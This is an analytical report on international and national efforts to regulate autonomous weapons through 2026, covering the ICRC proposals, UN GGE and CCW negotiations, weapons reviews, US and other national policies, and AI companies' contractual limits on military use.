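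The ICRC proposed wording for the second ban in August 2026. The ban would cover any target profile that represents people and any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. Engineers could not give a sentry gun an automatic mode for shooting at intruders under this ban, but a commander could still use the gun if a soldier approved each shot. Wood's small drone, which searches a headquarters for uniforms and rifles, would be illegal even if it killed fewer of the building's cleaners than a bomb would.

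The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could target people without a significant risk of killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Better sensors might weaken that argument, but they would not affect the ICRC's other reasons for the ban, which are that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. The ban would depend on what the sensor is designed to detect, so a weapon that targets tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews.

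For this reason the ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The target profile would have to use features that only military equipment has, so six wheels and a certain length would not be enough. A commander could not use the weapon against civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed to carry shells, even though they are lawful targets while they do so. The army would give up some lawful attacks to avoid hitting lorries that had returned to civilian use.

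### What the UN experts drafted

The UN group worked from a text by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. Most of the prohibitions in the December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS repeat existing law. For example, states may not attack civilians with an autonomous weapon or use one that cannot be used lawfully. They also may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

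The draft was more specific about how states should ensure human judgement and control. These measures were recommendations, since the verb was "should", but an army that followed them would have to give its engineers and commanders definite tasks:

| Measure in the December draft | The designer's task | The commander's task |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Build in a timer, a boundary and a counter | Set them for each mission |
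| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time | Freeze the software that selects targets | Approve any new area or type of target |
| Allow timely deactivation, or have the weapon destroy or disable itself | Provide a link, or a mechanism that works without one | Stop the weapon if she has a link |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | Explain how the weapon identifies and selects targets | Judge whether the attacks it may make would be lawful |

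The munition that killed the farmer might well have satisfied all of these requirements. The commander had confined it to one road and six hours, and its parameters did not change in flight. It had no data link, but the draft would have accepted a charge set to destroy it at the end of its search. A critic could object that six hours was too long, but the draft set no maximum. The case against the commander would have had to rest on the prohibition, and on whether she should have expected the families to return.

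The December draft also asked states to prevent and reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". For example, a designer would have to test whether her system mistakes shepherds' crooks for rifles, which would require pictures of shepherds. The word "unintended" narrows this considerably, because an engineer who counts being a young man as evidence that someone is a fighter has introduced that bias on purpose. Such a bias may even make the system's scores more accurate. A separate clause dealt with automation bias, which is a matter for the people who train the operators and design their screens.

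By July 2026, the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct which data, settings and people led to an attack. This is difficult for a munition that explodes, because the explosion destroys any records it has not already transmitted. Explainability means that somebody can find out why the system chose a particular truck. An engineer can do this easily if the system used a rule about wheels and heat, but a trained network may classify the truck with high confidence without anyone being able to tell that the classification was based on its canvas cover.

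### "Context-appropriate" and "meaningful" control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners generally prefer Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control". The two phrases would have much the same effect on the use of a ship's anti-missile gun, since even strict critics accept that a captain may switch it on and supervise it.

The difference matters when proper control is impossible. If control must be meaningful, somebody must have enough information, time and power to govern the attack, and an army that cannot provide this may not use the weapon. If control need only suit the context, a commander whose enemy is jamming all communications could argue that the context allows no supervision, so none is appropriate. A defender of the phrase would answer that the context also includes nearby villages. That may be right, but each army would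 interpret the phrase for itself, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group's last session ended on Friday 4 September. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether there would be any agreement. Late that night, all the participating states accepted a final report, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described as agreement on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

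They reached it by cutting the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, describes almost 15 hours of revisions on the final day, with the UN's cameras switched off and civil society observers out of the room. American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that the report no longer mentioned explainability, traceability, or design and development, and referred only to international humanitarian law instead of international law in general.

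The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, and neither government answered its questions. But other governments' public statements fit its account. Austria's delegate complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice.

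The dropped provision on reviewing targets may have been narrower than it sounds. Taken literally, it would have ruled out autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not autonomous if a person reviews every target before the attack. But the December draft had required only that a human assess the legal obligations, which a commander could do before launch.

The loss of "predictable" matters more. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. They can meet that requirement by knowing the weapon, even if engineers have not built it to be predictable or reliable. A commander who understands that her munition fails in fog one time in three should keep it out of fog, but the requirement does not oblige engineers to improve it.

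Removing the references to design has a similar effect. The December draft asked states to take its prohibitions into account when designing and developing weapons, as well as when using them. The final report still includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life. But engineers may already have settled how closely a truck must match the target profile, and a rule addressed mainly to users then affects that decision only if a commander refuses to use the weapon.

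The report retains a requirement for what the delegates called "control and human judgment". In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. Under the report's wording, a government could argue that a timer supplies the control and an officer supplies the judgement. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise both "directly or indirectly". Schmitt and Thurnher would accept that because they think a commander exercises judgement when she launches the weapon. Lieblich would accept it only if someone could still make an exception after launch.

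On the last day, Turkey's delegate put the narrowest interpretation on record, saying that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Earlier that week, another delegation had argued that the text needed human control so that investigators could determine who was responsible for a war crime. Both statements appear in United Nations transcripts. The two positions are compatible only if control before launch is enough to make the commander responsible for what follows.

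### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* gives the vote as 163 states in favour, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against and nine abstaining, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The previous year, the General Assembly had asked states only to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a state can vote to negotiate an instrument without wanting a treaty.

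The decision about a treaty lay with the 128 parties to the CCW, who met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, reports that these seven countries wanted to agree a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument. As WFTV points out, any state could block either plan because the convention works by consensus.

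At UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups. States then talked informally behind closed doors for much of the week. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mostly have codified existing law. One diplomat said a single delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought other countries were sheltering behind Russia.

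States did not adopt even a protocol of that kind. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", and states replaced it with "develop". Early on Saturday 21 November, they gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

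The new mandate is somewhat stronger than the one from the previous review conference. According to Human Rights Watch, states agreed in 2021 only to consider proposals and develop possible measures during ten days of meetings. This time they have agreed to produce an instrument, though it may be voluntary. Until they finish, the mandate places no obligations on designers or commanders.

Russia drew attention for opposing a treaty, but opposition was probably wider. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. France seems to have been more flexible, because its delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. More than 100 states wanted new law. The Guardian also counted China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, although both had abstained in October.

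### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. He accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also expected these weapons to reduce the harm of war. The American delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India's delegate warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing.

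Existing law already forbids an attacker to launch a weapon that she cannot direct at a military target, and the commander in the truck case would have broken it if she should have foreseen the families' return. A new treaty that only repeated these duties would not have saved the farmer.

States apply the same duties differently. France and Britain tolerate more doubt about whether a person is a civilian than the Netherlands does. Two allied armies could buy the same sentry gun, set it to fire at confidence levels of 0.8 and 0.99, and both claim to obey the law. Austria's delegate was referring to such differences when warning of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Codifying the existing rules would not help unless the negotiators also settled some of these differences.

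The ICRC's proposals go further, because they would forbid weapons that existing law allows. If a treaty banned target profiles of people, the profile alone would show whether a weapon was legal, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the commander knew. An inspector could check the profile before the weapon was used, if the state let the inspector in. The ban would also rule out any weapon with such a profile that protected civilians better than soldiers do. Russia's hope that future weapons will reduce harm is a reason to take that drawback seriously, but Russia has offered little evidence for it.

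States that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the CCW. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded them that they had other procedural options if consensus failed. Human Rights Watch has long pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW, though the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against leaving the CCW, saying that rival forums would deepen the divisions. A strict treaty among willing states would bind their designers, but it would protect civilians from anyone else's weapons only if it made the weapons so disreputable that other armies hesitated to use them.

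### Legal reviews of weapons that learn

States apply some existing law before a weapon reaches any commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the UN group to make such reviews part of a binding instrument. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts its own reviews.

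Lawyers can review a rifle by looking at its ammunition and accuracy, and their conclusion will still be correct in ten years. But whether a sentry gun that recognises attackers passes legal review depends on where the army puts it, because the same software will shoot more civilians on a market road than near the front line. The reviewers would have to approve the gun for particular conditions, and somebody would have to check later whether those conditions still hold.

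Machine learning also raises the question of when an updated weapon counts as a new one. Testing whether fewer than one in 100 of the people a system flags are civilians takes about 300 cases. If engineers update the software every week and the army repeats the test each time, it needs about 15,600 cases a year. An army will be tempted to test only the updates that matter. The December draft would have allowed this, since it required a review only if a modification had a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets. But an engineer who adds pictures of trucks in the rain may not expect the network to start relying on canvas to identify targets, and she would have to test the update to learn that the change was significant.

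No review can cover a system that learns during a mission, because the software that attacks is not the software that the lawyers approved. The obvious remedy is to freeze the software before launch. The American and French delegates both said in September that the group had not settled how to review modified systems, and France wanted further work on limiting how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, insisted that each state carry out reviews according to its own obligations. Governments also review their own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the reviews are done well.

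### Directive 3000.09 and other national policies

The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials have explained that this does not require manual control of the weapon. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon rather than each target.

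Designers must nevertheless show through realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Commanders must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. In cases of urgent military need,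 the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

The truck munition would have needed this approval because it attacks without an operator and does not defend a base. It could probably have been approved, since the designers could show that it stayed over its road and stopped after six hours, as the commander intended. The officials would have asked for evidence about civilian trucks, which might have helped the farmer, but the directive contains no required error rate.

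IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 and that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough that the government could loosen its practice without changing the wording. A change to the approval process would be more telling, because that process requires named officials to take responsibility for a particular weapon.

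Britain's 2022 policy uses similar language but applies the requirement more directly to the weapon's use. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the government has said it does not intend to develop weapons without it. British designers therefore have to provide for some human role, but the policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

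China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In a 2018 paper, it described the weapons at issue narrowly, as both impossible to terminate once launched and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Adding an off switch would therefore take a weapon out of that category. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

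### Conditions set by AI developers

AI companies can limit military use of their models through the terms on which they sell access. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

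Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve the models. A department spokesman replied that the department did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides' stated positions differed over who should decide when such a weapon was acceptable, but hardly at all over any weapon the department was planning.

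Both had a reasonable point. A developer knows better than most officers how its model fails, and a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But voters can remove a government and not a company's directors, and an army could hardly plan a war if each supplier could veto its tactics.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended these measures later that month while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation that the Defense Department had made under a different law. The company therefore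 remained excluded from the department's contracts that spring.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, helped American forces select almost 1,000 targets on the first day, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. Anthropic's condition allowed this as long as people approved the strikes. It would have barred an engineer from letting Claude select and attack targets on its own, but it did not limit how many of Claude's proposals one officer could approve in an hour.

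OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the order. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The 2023 directive does not require a human to approve each attack, so this clause excludes little by itself. OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, which may be the more effective limit because a munition without a data link could not use them.

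Such conditions bind one supplier and its customer. An army that dislikes them can turn to a competitor or use a model that anyone may download. For many weapons it needs neither, because its own engineers can train a small vision network to find a six-wheeled truck.
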